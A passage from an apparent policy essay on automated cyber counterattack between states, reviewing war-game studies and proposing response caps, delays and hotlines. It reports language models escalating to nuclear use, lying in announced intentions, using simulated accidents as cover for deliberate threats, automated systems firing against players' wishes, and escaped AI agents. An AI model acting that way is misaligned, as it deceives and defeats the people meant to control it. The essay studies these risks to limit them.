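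Automated defence may make war less likely. A government that expects to lose its power grid in the first second of a conflict has a strong reason to strike first, and a grid that can protect itself weakens that reason. Automated counterattack can have the opposite effect. If state B knows that state A's system will disable B's control network at the first sign of trouble, B has a reason to disable that system first.

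One objection to the second premise is that it is hard to counterattack repeatedly. Breaking into a foreign network usually takes preparation, and each side has secret access to a limited number of the other's computers. After a few exchanges, both might have nothing left to attack with. This objection was stronger ten years ago, before AI agents could find new ways in by themselves.

The third premise is true of the two systems together, but A can still test the limits without B's software. Engineers can check that a program never disables more than one server or keeps it down for more than ten minutes, whatever messages arrive.

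### How often cyber exchanges have led to force

The fourth premise seems to conflict with the record, because governments have usually paused. States have attacked one another through networks for over two decades and have seldom responded with physical force. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found about 110 cyber incidents, all between 20 of those pairs, and most did little damage. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

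In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the bombing is weak evidence that cyberattacks provoke physical force. A cyberattack seems to have replaced physical force the following month, when President Trump called off air strikes planned in retaliation for Iran's downing of an American drone, and US forces reportedly disabled Iranian military computers instead.

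In survey experiments for *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described hypothetical attacks on the United States to members of the American public and asked how the country should respond. Respondents were less supportive of retaliating with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with similar effects.

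The respondents were not the officials who would have to decide, and nobody had really attacked them. But if officials share their attitude, a program that applied the law faithfully would be stricter than people have been, and might use force where they would have held back. The law mostly judges a cyberattack by its effects, so the program would treat a wrecked power station the same way whether code or a bomb had wrecked it.

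In a later study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a war game with 580 players. Each team led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, and the researchers varied whether a team knew of a weakness in its own nuclear command network or a way into its rival's. Fear of a weakness did not lead players to use nuclear weapons at once, but it encouraged some to delegate or automate the decision to launch. Confidence that they could get into the rival's network led players to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. The first result supports the premise that rivals will automate, and suggests that they may do so when they trust their networks least.

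All these studies are also limited because a person decided how to respond in nearly every case. They are good evidence that people have been restrained, but automating the response would remove that restraint. Even if neither side used physical force, two automated systems could still escalate against each other and do enormous damage through networks.

### Machines in simulated wars

Researchers have used war games to study how machines would behave in a crisis. An early example appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Players represented the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a future where automated forces were common. At one point, systems that players had put into autonomous mode used force in an unforeseen situation, against the players' wishes. The researchers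 concluded that machine speed could cause accidental escalation and that machines might be worse than people at recognising attempts to calm a crisis. No actual AI took part, so the game mainly shows how experts expected such machines to behave.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, all now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for two weeks, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. One scenario began with a cyberattack, another with an invasion, and a third with neither. All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

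In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they were going to do, and could lie. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

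| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The models threatened each other readily, and at least one side made nuclear signals in every game. Threats seldom worked, and after a nuclear signal or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but none chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

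In games with no set end, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious and lost every time. In games with a final turn known in advance, it was far more aggressive and won most of the time. The numbers are small, but if its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against rivals, all six would have landed in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

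Accidents affected 86% of the games and produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action (a final nuclear warning in one, an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and the accident escalated it to all-out war. The same accident would have done much less harm if the model had been sending diplomatic protests.

It is harder to say what these games predict about a deployed system. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show that the models were more warlike than people would have been. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game played by real officials, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people. In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national security experts, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China.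 Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts, though Lamparth and colleagues also found that models and experts agreed on much of the overall approach.

The models in these games were also playing national leaders, who could do nearly anything a state can do. A deployed automated response system would have far fewer options, perhaps disabling two or three servers, and no nuclear weapons. Its instructions would also differ, which matters a great deal if a single fact about when the game ends can change a model's behaviour this much. A government should therefore test the system in the conditions where it plans to use it, and repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model. The simulations are a good reason not to assume that a model that was cautious in one test will be cautious in the next.

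### Speed, missing people and poor information

Speed, the absence of people and poor information can each make escalation more likely, but the argument about flash wars tends to merge them. The available cases mix them as well:

| Case | Too fast for people to review? | People absent from the decision? | Poor information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, 2010 | Individual trades, yes; the whole fall, no | From individual trades | Yes |
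| American suspicion of Iraq, 1998 | No | No | Yes |
| Patriot shooting down a British jet, 2003 | Nearly | No | Yes |
| RAND's war game | Yes | Yes, at the moment of firing | Yes |
| Payne's simulated crises | No | Yes | Yes, about accidents and intentions |

Poor information is present in every case, so it may well be the most important of the three factors. No case isolates the effect of speed. Payne's models had deadlines measured in turns and never had to decide within a second. His results therefore concern what happens when models replace leaders, and provide very little evidence about responses that come too fast to review.

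A better experiment would run the same crisis with the same model and change one thing at a time, such as whether a person may stop each response, how long that person has to do so, or whether each side learns which of the other's actions were accidents. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much of the danger would remain if a state slowed its system down and changed nothing else.

Removing people can make escalation more or less likely. An officer may doubt an alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but may also panic or want revenge. Keeping people involved does little good if they see only what the machines show them. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in May 2024. In their story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons and the leaders authorised the exchange themselves, but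 nobody was quite sure afterwards what had caused it.

### Limits, delays and hotlines

Response limits seem to be the most useful remedy under the formula above, because a state can adopt them without anyone's agreement. If A's system always responds with half the harm it has suffered, the exchange dies away even if B responds with 1.5 times the harm it suffers, because 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75, which is less than 1. A simpler rule would allow the system one response per incident and require a person to approve the next. If both states adopted that rule, an automated exchange would end after two responses.

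Under these limits, one response may not stop a real attack, and an enemy that knows the limit can plan to survive it. A fixed cap, such as one server for ten minutes, is safer than a ratio, such as half the harm suffered, because a system that misjudges the harm will also get the ratio wrong. In Payne's games, the accidents were worst when a player was already near the top of the scale. A fixed cap also helps with that, if a separate program enforces it and the same fault can't disable both that program and the response system.

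A forced delay before a counterattack gives people or other instruments time to find an error. The system would still block the incoming attack at once. The length of the delay should depend on what the state plans to do in the meantime. Ten seconds is enough to compare several sensors, but a telephone call to a power station takes minutes. The delay would defeat the counterattack's purpose only in the few cases where blocking fails and disabling a server immediately would prevent serious damage.

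Scharre favours a remedy closer to the stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he again compared flash crashes with a possible flash war. His interviewer, Rodriguez, summarised his view as being that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and that circuit breakers are vital. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania also wants armed forces to learn from the trading halts.

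The 2010 crash suggests that a pause works better when everyone pauses together. As prices fell, many firms' trading systems paused independently for safety, which removed buyers and made the fall steeper. The five-second halt worked partly because it applied to everyone trading the contract. A state can safely stop its counterattacks unilaterally as long as it keeps blocking attacks, but pausing its whole defence would leave it exposed unless its rival paused too.

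Two governments could agree that their systems would go back to only blocking attacks after a certain number of responses, or when either side sent an agreed signal. Each would have to trust the other's software without being able to inspect it. An attacker might also forge the signal to switch off the victim's counterattack. The victim's system would still block attacks, though, so that risk may be worth taking to stop a war that neither side wants.

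Hotlines are too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, but they could stop people from continuing it. A could tell B that the shutdown was a mistake, which B can't determine from its instruments, but only if A knows this itself. OpenAI took nine days to link the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, so a hotline would have gone unused for most of that time.

It also requires someone to answer the call and believe the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. When an accident made one of Payne's models look more aggressive than it had intended, the model sometimes used the accident as cover for a deliberate threat. A government might be equally tempted to call a deliberate attack a malfunction. A's claim of a malfunction would be more credible if A had also stopped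 the response and offered to repair the damage.

### The US–China measures of 2026

The United States and China took a first step towards such a channel in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI dialogue, which was to hold its next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

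Some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to disclose. The channel's value will depend largely on those details. If governments have to report only attacks they ordered, the requirement will miss escaped AI agents and exercises that go wrong, the incidents that most need explaining.

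Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

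Even if both governments keep to it, Bessent's wording leaves much room for automated counterattack. Disabling one server for ten minutes is hardly a "major military operation", and a person is arguably "involved" if a minister approved the conditions for a counterattack three months before the system acted. The agreement is most useful for decisions that take hours or days, such as whether to follow a cyberattack with missiles. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

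The two governments could still build on the agreement. They might define "major" by the harm a response could do, or agree that neither will let software counterattack the other's power grids or nuclear command networks. Each could adopt such a rule without giving up much, although neither could easily check that the other was obeying it.

### Two systems and one server

Suppose the code in A's power grid is only a spying tool, and A's exercise data reaches the live system. The system disables the server in C. B has also automated its side, so when its tool loses contact, B's software switches to a second server in another country and sends the tool a new component.

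A's system now detects a real delivery to the code in the grid, from a server that is new to it. The delivery seems to confirm the first alarm, although A's own mistake caused it. If A's ministers allowed the system to disable any server that sends such a component, it will disable the second server too. B's software may then try a third. Each round affects another country and gives A's system more evidence of an attack.

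If the ministers named only the server in C and allowed one shutdown, A's system falls back on isolating substations. A's engineers then have time to discover that their own exercise set off the first alarm. B has lost a server for ten minutes, and C has grounds for complaint.

B's system might be more aggressive and cut the power at several substations when it loses the server. The limits on A's system would still prevent another automatic counterattack, but A's ministers would now be deciding how to respond to a real attack, and someone would first have to tell them that A had started the exchange.
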